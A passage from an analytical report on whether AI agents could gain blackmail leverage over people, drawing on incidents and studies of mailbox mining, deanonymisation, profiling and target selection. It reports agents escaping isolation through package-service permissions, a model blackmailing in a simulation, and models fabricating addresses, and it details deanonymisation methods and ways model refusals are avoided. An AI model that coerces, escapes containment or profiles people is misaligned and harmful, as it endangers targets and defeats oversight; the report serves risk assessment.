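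The agents in these incidents found their access themselves, but investigators have not inferred that any of them was looking for leverage over someone. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score, the agent in Australia was collecting figures on medical spending, and the Claude models were trying to win a hacking exercise. Anthropic saw no evidence in its six runs that a model was pursuing a goal of its own.

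This evidence has some gaps. METR had to review more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and its investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some of the activity was also missing from the data. If a few agents had searched for gossip about Hugging Face's staff, the review could have missed it. The findings about Medicare and the three organisations come largely from the companies whose models caused the damage.

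Later disclosures also suggest that there were more incidents than the best-known ones. In Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), the number of organisations warned is far larger than the number of incidents OpenAI has described in detail. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the safety of its testing. Inc. Russia reports that the lawsuit refers to at least 80 incidents and alleges that some involved access to employees' personal data. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety.

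If the attorney general is right, agents have already reached personal information by breaking in, but that would not show that they set out to get it. An agent that finds a personnel file while looking for test answers may ignore it, though the file could still matter later if the agent keeps a copy or passes it on. The agents in the OpenAI tests left credentials on their message board, where agents in later runs found and used them. Similarly, one agent could in principle collect personal information for no particular reason and another could use it. A person can also give an agent a purpose for the information, as happened in a 2025 data-extortion campaign.

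### What limiting access achieves

The obvious safeguard is to give an agent only the access its task requires. Jacqui Muller, a researcher quoted by Mawson (2026) in *AI breaks through to the other side*, recommends this along with isolation, monitoring and a way for people to switch the system off. An agent that books travel might get access to a calendar but no mail, and one that answers customers might get a shared inbox but not the staff's own. Unlike safety training, this safeguard doesn't depend on how the model behaves. A permissive system prompt can make a model much more likely to blackmail someone, but the model still can't use an affair it has no way to read about.

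If a company gives 100 agents access to one mailbox each, instead of giving one agent access to all 100, some agent can still read any secret in them, but no agent can easily combine information from different mailboxes. The news that Kyle planned to wipe Alex might be in one mailbox and the e-mails about Kyle's affair in another. An agent that saw only one of the two would have either a motive to threaten Kyle or a secret to threaten him with, but not both. Separate accounts also make it easier to trace what each agent did and to cut off one without stopping the rest.

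This only works if the agents are actually separate. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents from one another, but METR found that the minimal permissions needed to install software packages were enough for them to exchange messages. Many of them also shared a single credential for the package service. Agents took over that service in late June. When OpenAI discovered this in early July, it removed the shared credential from new research workloads and restricted the requests that agents could make. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet through a different flaw, so the limits on access had delayed them by a few days at most.

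Limits can also protect one organisation and leave others exposed. Anthropic ran its tests on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or its customers' data, and reports no breach of either. This separation did not protect the three outside organisations. The first two that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. Services Australia heard from OpenAI 84 days after the breach of its portal. Until then, nobody there could have warned people whose information the agent might have taken.

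When an agent has permission to read private information, the main difficulty is that the useful and damaging material are often in the same place. A company can easily keep an agent that books travel out of the personnel files, but an agent that helps the personnel department has to read complaints about named employees. Email is even harder to restrict, because a service can limit an agent to certain folders or dates but cannot reliably tell which messages contain a secret. Rules about how an agent may use what it reads are weaker than limits on what it can read. In the simulation with the board member Raj, Gemini used the note about his relationship even though the note was explicitly off limits for board matters.

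Revoking an agent's access stops it from reading more, but does not recover what it has already copied elsewhere. When OpenAI disclosed the leak of its users' images, it had removed most of them from the outside services and was still trying to get the rest deleted.

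## Can a model find compromising material in mail and files it can read?

At least one model has found compromising material in real e-mails. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the mail of 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The model correctly worked out that one of them was having an affair with a coworker. The researchers had not written the e-mails or told the model to look for an affair, so this is better evidence than Summit Bridge that a model can recognise leverage. But the model found only one such secret, and nobody knows how many others it missed.

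### When an embarrassing fact becomes leverage

Most private information is of no use to a blackmailer. Carlini and colleagues say that blackmail material has to be sensitive and something the person would not want revealed. An agent sorting through a mailbox needs a slightly longer test: the fact must be true, or at least provable enough for others to believe it; the people whose reaction the target fears must not already know it; and its release must make the target lose something he cares about, such as his marriage or his job.

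Suppose an agent learns that a man is heavily in debt. If his wife already knows and his employer wouldn't care, threatening to reveal the debt gives the agent no leverage, even if the debt embarrasses him. Secrecy is the hardest part to judge from a mailbox, because people seldom write down what others don't know. The target usually knows whether others know, so he can safely ignore the threat if the agent guesses wrong. In Summit Bridge, Kyle's angry reply to Jessica was an unusually clear clue.

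Passwords and card numbers are also secret and valuable, but a thief would normally use or sell them rather than threaten their owner. The number of passwords a model finds therefore measures how well it reads, and is only weak evidence that it could spot leverage.

### One affair in 150 mailboxes

About half a million Enron e-mails became public through a federal investigation into the company's collapse. Carlini and colleagues sorted them into 150 overlapping sets, each containing everything that one employee had sent or received, and asked the model to describe everyone that employee was e-mailing.

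The model described one woman as apparently the wife of John G., an options trader, because the two wrote about groceries and errands and expressed affection. It described another as someone he was romantically involved with while married. He and this second woman flirted by e-mail, met secretly and arranged breakfasts and rides to work. Neither set of messages was enough to show an affair by itself, so the model had to combine them. In Summit Bridge, a single exchange of two e-mails revealed the affair.

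Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reliably find the affair, and the researchers estimate that running it on the whole collection would cost several thousand dollars.

The researchers supplied the access and sorted the material. They also asked about relationships, which is more likely to turn up an affair than, for example, a padded expense claim. But the question was neutral, and the model identified the affair by itself. Carlini and colleagues present the result as evidence that a model can work out what would serve to blackmail someone. That is harder than the task they set, which did not require the model to assess how useful the affair would be as leverage, which of John's contacts must not find out, or whether he could be made to do anything to keep it secret.

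### Passwords, phone calls and photographs

The same paper reports several other searches, and their error rates vary widely. Precision is the share of reported finds that are correct, and recall is the share of all true cases that the search finds.

| Material | What the model reported | Share correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron e-mails | Over 600 passwords | Over 95 per cent | $60 to $100 |
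| 83,741 scanned pages about the Kennedy assassination | 767 social security numbers | 92 per cent (708) | Not stated |
| 680 Enron audio recordings | Three clearly incriminating discussions | Not stated | Up to $15 |
| One million images from the web | 210 images with sensitive financial content | 6 per cent (12) | About $10,000, at one cent each |

Carlini and colleagues compare the model's search for passwords with that of data loss prevention software, which companies use to stop secrets leaking out. The software found slightly more than 300 passwords, with a precision just below 70 per cent, and cost only $1.50 to run. The researchers calculate that the model would still be more profitable for a thief if a password is worth more than 40 cents and weeding out false finds costs nothing.

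The older software's results also depend heavily on the language of the documents. When the researchers translated 1,000 Enron documents into ten other languages, it found 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, less than a tenth of its total in English. The models' totals varied by about 6 per cent across languages. In the scanned Kennedy files, the older software, run on the output of a standard text-recognition program, found 142 social security numbers, about a fifth as many as the model.

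The audio test comes closest to a search for leverage. Carlini and colleagues gave Gemini 23 hours of recordings, averaging about two minutes each, and asked it to rate how damaging each would be if it became public. In one call, somebody asks for an invented reason to shut down equipment for a switch repair and adds that the outage must not look planned in advance. The model flagged this as possible market manipulation. Nobody on the call says they are breaking the law, so the model had to infer why the speakers would want it kept quiet. The search cost $15 and found three such calls, or about $5 for each. The researchers don't report how many incriminating calls the model missed.

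The image search went much worse. Of the 210 images flagged, 187 were harmless, such as stock photographs and mock credit cards, and the model had misclassified some of the others. Searches for rare items often have low precision. If a mailbox holds 3,300 messages, about the Enron average, and five are compromising, a model that catches 90 per cent of the compromising messages and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest will report about 37 messages, of which 4 or 5 are real. An agent would have to check the flagged messages before it threatened anyone.

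Errors may not matter much to a criminal. Carlini and colleagues argue that if 10 per cent of attempts fail because the model hallucinated, the attacker loses only 10 per cent of the value. Their argument is more convincing for stolen passwords than for blackmail. Trying a wrong password takes almost no effort, but a man falsely accused of an affair may go straight to the police. An agent that needs one particular person to give in may not get a second try.

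### What the Enron result leaves open

No one has listed every secret in the Enron mail that could have served as blackmail material, so we don't know what share of them the model found. John G.'s affair, which it did find, could have been the only one or one of ten. The result also doesn't show whether the model can find evidence of fraud, addiction or illness, which the researchers' question might not have brought up.

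*A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) provides a partial answer key. It starts with Enron e-mails that people had labelled, including as purely personal or as personal but in a professional context, and uses automatic methods to extend the labels to the whole corpus. Researchers can use it to measure how often a model recognises a personal message. But most personal messages are harmless, and an incriminating message may be entirely about business, like the call about the switch. The automatic labels also contain errors, so a model's score partly measures how closely its output matches another program's.

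A second doubt is whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet relied on memory. The Enron e-mails have been public for more than 20 years, and the model may have seen them, or articles about them, during training. Repeating the test with the names changed would help, though a model might still recognise the messages.

Two of the companion tests largely avoid this problem. The government released the Kennedy scans in March 2025, probably too late for the models to have trained on them. For the other test, the researchers used 540 photographs that one of them had taken on his phone in 2024. One model described each photograph and Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarised the descriptions. The summary included relatives' names, birth dates and addresses, the researcher's travels, and medical information from a scanned invoice. The models can't have memorised any of this from a public collection, so they can clearly extract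 private facts from unfamiliar files. But the test covers only one person and doesn't include a secret as subtle as John's.

The mail's age also matters, because it dates from around 2001, when people may have put things in their work e-mail that they would now send through a messaging app. Carlini and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the number of secrets of any kind in the corpus. Evidence of affairs might be less common in a modern work mailbox and much more common on a modern phone.

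### What it costs to read a mailbox

Carlini and colleagues use a simple model of what an attack is worth to a criminal:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a weakness and developing the attack

Developing an attack costs the same whether it hits ten people or ten million, so criminals have preferred attacks that work on everybody, such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many people would pay more to keep a particular secret than to get their files back, but hiring someone to read each victim's mail costs too much. Some gangs therefore threaten to publish gigabytes of stolen data without knowing what is in it. Intel 471's *Cybercriminals and AI* (2024) mentions a criminal who claimed to be searching such data with Meta's Llama model.

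Suppose a model reads mailboxes at a cost of m each and finds a usable secret in a fraction f of them. If a threatened victim pays an amount d with probability q, the average profit per mailbox is fqd − m, before fixed costs.

If the whole Enron search cost $3,000 (the paper gives only "several thousand"), each mailbox cost $20. With one secret in 150 mailboxes and a 30 per cent chance of payment, the criminal would need $10,000 from each victim who pays to break even. Carlini and colleagues thought their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable.

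They expected this to change, because the price of a given level of model performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years. If prices kept falling at those rates for a year and a half after the paper appeared, they would drop by a factor of 3 to 30 by late 2026. Reading an Enron mailbox would then cost about $0.70 to $7, and the break-even payment would be about $330 to $3,300. These figures are projected from the paper's range and assume a mailbox of the same size. One with ten times as much text would cost about ten times as much to read.

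An agent that already works inside a company's mail system doesn't need to make a profit, and its operator pays for the reading. If it has to read the messages anyway to do its job, noticing a secret adds almost nothing to the cost.

### Searching instead of reading everything

Searching a mailbox for particular messages takes much less work than reading all of it, but agents still spend considerable effort on searching. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that file searches take up about 43 per cent of an agent's steps and 28 per cent of its costs, averaged over several benchmarks. Agents also search more when files have uninformative names and lie deep in nested folders.

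Agents are good at finding specific information in e-mail. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) asked 400 questions about individual Enron inboxes. Their system retrieved five e-mails for each question and passed them to GPT-5.6 Terra, which answered 92.8 per cent correctly. Hinting at the question instead of asking it directly lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. When the right e-mail was not retrieved, the model was much more likely to answer confidently than to say the information was missing.

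Each of those questions had a known answer in a known e-mail, but someone looking for an unknown secret can't ask so precisely. An assistant that sees five e-mails at a time may never open the one that matters, or may see the messages to the wife and the messages to the lover weeks apart. The Enron experiment avoided this problem by giving the model all of John's mail at once, which cost far more.

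Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *HippoCamp*, set tasks closer to uncovering an unknown secret. They built three simulated personal computers from more than 2,000 files belonging to real people and asked 581 questions. Some asked for particular facts, and others required the agent to infer a person's habits or preferences from evidence scattered across calendars, photographs, voice memos and notes. The best system, ChatGPT's agent mode, got 62.8 per cent of the factual questions right and 48.3 per cent of the questions about habits. It often took 10 to 15 minutes to answer a question. The systems date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

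Scores varied widely depending on whose files the agent searched. On factual questions, ChatGPT's agent mode scored 90.3 per cent on a legal executive's files and 31.2 per cent on a student's, which were less formal and involved more people. This would make blackmail harder, because personal secrets are more likely to turn up in files like the student's. Some of the errors would also ruin a threat. When asked what the user did each week for his health, one agent invented a health journal and then claimed it couldn't open the file. ChatGPT's agent found real health records but attributed the routine to the user's pet.

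Scores are higher on some other collections. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) reports that an agent using Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 82.2 per cent of questions about a set of documents, and 73 per cent of those that spanned more than one document. The same model did almost as well with an ordinary file search and no agent to direct it.

Unlike the Enron experiment, a laboratory prototype gives an estimate of recall. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) planted ten sensitive files among a few hundred on each test machine and had two open-weight models pick them out. Overall, the smaller model found 63 per cent of the sensitive files and the larger found 69 per cent. On personal computers, the figures were 78 and 83 per cent. Both models did much worse on an industrial controller, where many of the sensitive files mattered to the machine's operation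 and were not private.

These figures are only a rough guide. Many of the planted files had names that gave away their contents, such as a tax return or a list of passwords, and a love letter is unlikely to be so clearly labelled. The researchers report no rate of false alarms. They also say that the larger model found all ten files in at least 90 per cent of runs, which is impossible if it found only 69 per cent of them overall. The larger model was better than the smaller one at recognising sensitive files but much less likely to open them. It usually refused when asked for their contents, and completed that step in only 10 to 40 per cent of runs, depending on the machine.

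Lawyers do a similar search when a court case obliges a company to hand over relevant documents. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) re-examines a case study in which a generative AI tool had 87.7 per cent recall and 28.6 per cent precision. An older process combining machine learning with human review had 64.4 per cent recall and 39.2 per cent precision. According to the paper, human reviewers had filtered the older process's results but not the AI tool's, and the two are almost equally effective when treated the same way. Even though lawyers had defined what they wanted, about five in seven of the documents the AI tool selected were irrelevant.

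### Does everyone have something to hide?

In *Are large language models worth it?*, a talk published six months after the Enron paper, Carlini (2025) made a much broader claim. He thinks few people have had an affair, lied on a résumé or cheated in an exam, but that it is "very likely" that everyone has something a blackmailer could use, and that a model with access to their computer could find it. He offers no data for the claim. He discloses in the talk that he works at Anthropic.

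The reasoning is plausible, because a person who is unlikely to have any particular damaging secret may still be likely to have at least one. If there are 50 kinds of secret and each person has a 5 per cent chance of having each, independently, then about 92 per cent of people have at least one. But the result depends heavily on the 5 per cent figure, which is a guess. If the chance is 1 per cent for each kind, the share of people with at least one secret falls to about 40 per cent.

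The researchers found one affair in 150 mailboxes, but they had asked about relationships and had only work e-mail, so the result doesn't refute the claim that everyone has a secret. Even if everyone does, an agent can't use a secret that the person never wrote down or that the model fails to recognise. If one person in four has left evidence of a secret in their files, and a model recognises half of those cases, it will find leverage over one person in eight.

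A criminal can ask for less when the secret is minor, and can ignore people who have nothing to hide. An agent using blackmail to make one particular engineer cancel its replacement has a fixed demand and a fixed target, and that engineer may be one of the seven in eight people with nothing to hide.

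## Can an agent build leverage from public information?

An agent without access to someone's mail or files can still read public information about them. Investigators call gathering and combining this information open-source intelligence (OSINT), and agents have become good at it. In recent experiments, agents identified the people behind many pseudonymous accounts and compiled long profiles of named people for a few dollars each. But most of what they found would not worry anyone, and none of the experiments measured how much of it a target would pay to keep private.

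### Why most public facts give no leverage

A few ordinary facts can single out one person, because each fact rules out most of the people who fit the others. Suppose a country has ten million adults. If one in 50 lives in a certain city, one in 200 of those is a vet, and one in 100 of the city's vets plays the bassoon, only ten people remain. A fourth fact that fits just one of the ten identifies her. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an older finding that postcode, birth date and gender alone could identify 87 per cent of the US population. A skilled investigator used to need hours to extract such facts from ordinary writing, but language models now do it cheaply.

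A profile alone does not give an agent leverage, because the vet's family and employer probably already know about her job and her bassoon. She may have published both facts herself.

A threatener who relies on public sources also can't promise that the material will stay hidden, because anyone else can find it. Leverage from private mail usually doesn't have this weakness. Suppose the target is sure that the threatener would publish after a refusal and keep quiet after a payment, but sees a 30 per cent chance that somebody else will put the facts together anyway. In the notation used earlier, r is 1 and s is 0.3, so the most the target should pay falls from h to 0.7h.

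Public information can still hurt someone if the people whose opinions matter to them don't know it, or don't know whom it concerns. An agent might link a pseudonymous confession to a name, infer something the person never stated, or combine facts that look harmless separately.

### Putting a name to an account

Deanonymisation means linking a pseudonymous account or record to a named person. Lermen and colleagues tested it on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they could confirm because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a description of each user and asked who it was. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for almost all the others. It therefore identified 67 per cent of the users, and 90 per cent of the names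 it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

These users had never tried to hide and probably revealed more about themselves than someone with a secret would. The agent did worse on 36 people who had discussed their careers on Reddit. It named nine correctly and one wrongly.

An agent that wants something from a particular person has to work in the other direction, from the name to the hidden account. Lermen and colleagues tested this with 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their system, which combined several models, found the right account for 45 per cent of the profiles at 99 per cent precision. A method adapted from a 2008 attack on anonymised Netflix ratings found the right account for 0.1 per cent.

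Every profile in that test had a matching account, but an agent's target might not have one. Suppose half the people in a position like Kyle's have a pseudonymous account, the agent finds 45 per cent of those accounts, and one in ten of the accounts it finds contains something damaging. The agent would then get leverage over Kyle about 2 per cent of the time.

A person's posts in different forums are much easier to link when the person has written more. In a test with 9,781 Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues tried to match each user's posts in a large film forum with the same user's posts in smaller ones. At 90 per cent precision, they matched 3 per cent of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

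In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested newer models on 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best of their 15 set-ups identified 47 to 48 per cent of the people. Three open-weight models identified 15 to 28 per cent without web search, from what they had learned in training, so taking down a web page doesn't always protect the person it describes.

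Their most useful result for judging threats is that the names marked with higher confidence were more often right. The six strongest set-ups were right about 18 to 45 per cent of all the names they proposed, but about 89 to 97 per cent of those they marked as high or very high confidence. An agent could therefore threaten only the people it was sure about. This doesn't work equally well for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right only 44 per cent of the time when it expressed high confidence, compared with 97 per cent when it expressed very high confidence.

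The accounts and interviews in these studies were mostly about work and hobbies. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used material closer to what could serve as leverage, search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006 without users' names. An agent running on Gemini examined 40 histories and named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm. The researchers had picked histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, so one in four is not a general success rate.

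People type things into a search engine that they would never post. Ko and colleagues point out that once a search history has a name attached, its queries about illness, legal trouble or debt become part of that person's record. In this case the embarrassing material was already public, and the agent supplied the name that could make it harmful. But very few people's search histories are public.

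Writing style can also reveal who wrote an anonymous text. In The Argument's *i can never talk to an ai anonymously*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes asking Claude Opus 4.7 to guess who wrote her unpublished drafts. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the model named her every time from 150-word passages. The model also identified a Semafor journalist from part of his 2019 book, but this is a weaker test because the book may have been in its training data. The blog post *claude knows who you are* reports that the model also recognised less famous writers, but failed with one of them when the passage was much shorter. These are informal trials on people who publish a lot. Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

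### From thousands of candidates to millions

Lermen and colleagues measured how recall changes as the number of candidate accounts grows, holding precision at 90 per cent. The figures for a million or more accounts are projections.

| Candidate accounts | Share of people matched correctly (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68 |
| 10,000 | 63 |
| 89,000 | 55 |
| 1 million (projected) | 45 |
| 100 million (projected) | 27 |

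Each tenfold increase costs about nine percentage points. The researchers fitted the line

recall = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N),

where N is the number of candidates. The last row extends the line to a pool more than a thousand times larger than any they tested, so it is little more than a guess. In a separate test on Reddit accounts, the projection for a million candidates was about 35 per cent.

A person is harder to identify in a larger pool because more people fit the description by coincidence. If a description fits one person in 100,000 by chance, there is a 1 per cent chance of a false match among 1,000 strangers. Among a million strangers there will be about ten false matches, and an agent that can't tell them from the right person has a one in 11 chance of choosing correctly. One more clue, true of one stranger in 100, would reduce the expected number of false matches to 0.1. Someone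 who has revealed more about themselves can therefore be easier to find, even in a much larger pool.

The table also assumes that every person has a match. In practice an agent will often examine accounts whose owners it has no way of identifying, and it may name somebody anyway. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts whose owners can be found. Among those accounts, the agent names the right owner for a share T and the wrong person for a share M. Among the remaining accounts, it names someone for a share F, and that name is always wrong.

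Two attempts to re-identify people in the same set of real interviews suggest that π is about 4 per cent. Anthropic had published 1,250 interviews with professionals after removing identifying details. Wen and Li verified matches for 43 of them, and *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53 with verifiable evidence pointing to one person or a small group. The true share could be higher, because the researchers could not confirm every correct guess.

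Suppose the agent tries to name the owners of 1,000 accounts, and only 40 of those owners can be found. It names half of the 40 correctly and 5 per cent wrongly, and it names somebody for 5 per cent of the other 960. It will produce 20 correct names and 50 wrong ones (2 plus 48), so its precision, the share of its names that are correct, is 29 per cent. If all 1,000 owners could be found, the same agent would produce 500 correct names and 50 wrong ones, a precision of 91 per cent. If only ten could be found, its precision would be 9 per cent.

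The agent can make fewer mistakes by naming people only when the evidence is very strong. Lermen and colleagues estimate that it could still find 9 per cent of the identifiable people at 90 per cent precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. To be that precise, it could wrongly name somebody for only about one unmatched account in a million, but the researchers tested about 5,000. Their estimate implies that the system made no such mistakes in that sample at its strictest setting, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06 per cent. At that upper limit, a search through a million accounts would produce nine correct names and about 600 wrong ones.

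### Inferring what a person never stated

Staab and co-authors showed in 2023 that language models can infer someone's location, occupation or income from ordinary posts. In one example, a writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. From these details, a model can infer the writer's city and approximate age.

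*GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a newer system that organises a user's posts into a network of linked facts before drawing conclusions. It inferred 86.7 per cent of attributes correctly on SynthPAI, a test set of artificial profiles with eight attributes, and 84.6 per cent on a second dataset. Simpler systems that just read the text did about as well, but GraphProfiler cites supporting posts for over 98 per cent of its conclusions. Removing those posts hurt its accuracy much more than removing the same number at random. A threatener could use the cited posts as proof. The user could also remove that proof by deleting only those few posts, unless someone had already copied them.

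Accurately inferring someone's age, income and occupation is weak evidence that an agent could gain leverage, because the person's family usually knows all three. Inferring a hidden illness or a pregnancy would be far more damaging, but both are rare, so many of a model's positive results would be wrong. There is also little research on this kind of inference. In *Position* (2025), Mireshghallah and Li found that it accounted for only 5.8 per cent of published work on privacy and language models.

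Photographs can reveal where someone was. *Not Where You Think* (2026) tested reasoning models on images with no hidden location data or famous landmarks, and reports that the models could still infer locations from what was visible. *GEO-Detective* (2025) describes an agent that combines a model's reasoning with external tools, and finds that this combination increases the risk most for photographs that are hard to place. But a location gives an agent leverage only if it contradicts what the person has told somebody, as when a man takes a holiday picture in Lisbon after telling his wife he would be in Leeds.

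### Joining scattered facts about a named person

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts with a person's name and main affiliation and collects everything it can find about them. They first tested it on 30 consenting computer scientists, who have unusually large public records.

| | Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Facts per person | 96 | 15 |
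| Share correct | 93 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Time per person | 21 minutes | 18 minutes |

The agent cost less than $3 per person. The researchers then repeated the test with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. Using GPT-4.1, the agent found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92 per cent of them as correct. Nobody had a complete list of what was public about each volunteer, so the study couldn't measure what share of it the agent found.

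Most of the facts about the scientists concerned their achievements and online presence, which they would be unlikely to pay to hide. But the agent also inferred some things that no single source stated. From one volunteer's posts about cafés and restaurants, it worked out a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of this and was deeply shocked. This information would be more useful to a stalker or a fraudster than to a blackmailer, because the volunteer's friends and family presumably knew it already.

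Scattered facts become leverage when they together reveal something the person has concealed. For example, a man may have told his employer he was too ill to work on a day when a running club lists him as finishing a race. Chen and colleagues did not ask their agent to look for contradictions like this, or to judge which conclusions a person would fear. The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer also researched him online first.

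Longer stories are also more likely to contain a mistake. If each fact independently has a 93 per cent chance of being right, a story that depends on five of them has about a 70 per cent chance of being entirely right.

### What a mistake does to a threat

Agents make two kinds of mistake: attaching true facts to the wrong person and inventing facts about the right one. Namesakes cause many of the first kind. Chen and colleagues note that people with a common name are hard to tell apart, whereas an unusual username leads straight to its owner. Wen and Li found that when the right name appeared in the search results but the model settled on a different answer, it named a specific innocent person 82 per cent of the time. The Piper trials had similar errors. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* quotes Piper as saying that ChatGPT and Gemini attributed one of her drafts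 to two other real writers.

Fabricated claims are most common when a model can't look anything up. Without web access, DeepSeek V3 gave Chen and colleagues about three claims per person, all false. Web access doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Meta AI's research mode supplied 18 claims per person, and fewer than 1 per cent were correct.

A woman threatened over posts she never wrote has as little reason to pay as a man falsely accused of an affair. The threat might still work if other people would believe she wrote them, but the agent's evidence would have to convince them, and it points to someone else. A single false detail can also weaken an otherwise accurate threat, because it shows the target that the sender is guessing.

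The target can deny even a correct identification, because a match based on hobbies and turns of phrase is only probable, whereas a leaked e-mail carries its author's name. Suppose exposure would cost the target 100 if everybody believed it, but she thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that they will. Then h is effectively 40, and with r at 0.6 and s at 0.1, the most she should pay falls from 50 to 20.

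Checking the facts first would help, but it is slow. Chen and colleagues had to verify about 8,000 facts by hand for one of their systems, which is why they limited their first group to 30 people. An agent working alone would have to check its conclusions with the same search tools and judgement that produced the errors.

### What the models refuse to do

Most of these researchers used commercial models through ordinary paid access, so the developers' safeguards were presumably on, but they stopped little. When Lermen and colleagues gave their agent interviews with 33 scientists, it correctly identified nine, by the researchers' own judgement, and misidentified two. It refused or gave no answer for the other 22, and the researchers don't report how many of those were refusals. In their Reddit experiment, a model declined to summarise 83 users' comments because the content was inappropriate,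 not to protect anyone's privacy.

Refusals also depended on the model's tools and the product or agent it ran in. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to profile 70 per cent of people when it had no web access, and none when it had web search and extended reasoning. Google's Deep Research product, which uses the same model, refused every time. In the researchers' own agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 3 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 30 per cent. Adding an instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks had almost no effect, probably because each step looks like routine summarising or sorting. For the same reason, Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can reliably block deanonymisation.

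Wen and Li got better results with a similar instruction. On 143 interviews that at least one model had solved before, it cut average accuracy from 75 to 22 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped naming anyone, although its searches still found the right person's name in 62 per cent of cases. Withholding the name protects people from a curious user, but much less from an agent seeking leverage for itself, because the agent still has the name.

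Some models identify people without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave models two ten-record tables with exactly one person in common and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of clue, and GPT-5 did so in 0 to 25 per cent. Matching tables this small is easy, so these figures mostly measure how inclined each model is to identify someone. A privacy instruction cut Claude's rate to 7 per cent and barely affected its ordinary work. But when the user openly asked for a named person's record, the same instruction raised Claude's failure rate on its assigned tasks from about 1 per cent to more than 50 per cent.

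An operator can avoid these safeguards by running an open-weight model on private machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use. Two such models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among Wen and Li's five most accurate set-ups.

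## Can an agent work out whom to pressure and get a message to them?

An agent with leverage has to identify the person who can grant its demand, find a working address or account for that person, and send something they will read. Researchers have tested the last two tasks much more than the first. In a large field experiment with real staff addresses, about nine in ten messages arrived. Agents in another project had to find addresses themselves and made most of them up.

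### Finding the person who can give way

Suppose an agent asks for more computing time and a committee of seven refuses by four votes to three. The refusal comes in an e-mail sent by the committee's secretary, who has no vote, and signed by the chair, who voted in favour. To reverse the decision, the agent has to change the mind of one of the four members who voted against it, but the e-mail doesn't name them. If the committee was only applying a spending limit set by the finance director, even those four can't approve the request, and the agent would have to pressure the director, who never appears in the correspondence.

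Suppose each of the four opponents has a 30 per cent chance of giving in to a threat. An agent that threatens one of the seven members at random then has about a 17 per cent chance of success (4/7 × 0.3). If it threatens all four opponents, the chance that at least one gives in is 76 per cent. But if each also has a 35 per cent chance of reporting the threat, and one report is enough to stop the agent, the chance that somebody gives in and nobody reports it is only 16 per cent. That is about half the chance the agent would have if it threatened only one known opponent.

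The agents in Summit Bridge and in the simulation with the board member Raj did not face this problem. A mailbox contains clues to who holds power, such as job titles and records of who approved earlier requests, but titles can be misleading, as the chair's would be here.

An experiment by Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, comes closer to testing whether a model takes account of a recipient's role. They asked Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to improve an e-mail seeking investment in a company. The company's files revealed that its main client was using the product for surveillance of ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model added a warning about this in 65 per cent of runs when the e-mail was going to investors. Changing only the recipient gave these rates:

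| Recipient | Share of runs with a warning (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Company board | 88 |
| Reporter | 29 |
| Regulator | 23 |
| Landlords | 11 |

The rates followed the recipient's financial stake in the company more closely than their ability to do anything about the surveillance. The model distinguished between recipients, but a coercer needs to know who has the power to act. The scenario also named the recipient each time. And the rates measure what one model did, which may differ from what it understood about each person's powers.

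### What happened when agents wrote to strangers

AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives several models their own computers, internet access and a group chat, and sets them open-ended goals. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in which four Claude models tried to send about 300 e-mails. They wrote to charities about a tool for checking who is eligible for benefits, which they were promoting to reduce global poverty, and to games journalists and podcast hosts to make a puzzle game popular. The models invented most of the addresses, and only a few dozen messages reached a person.

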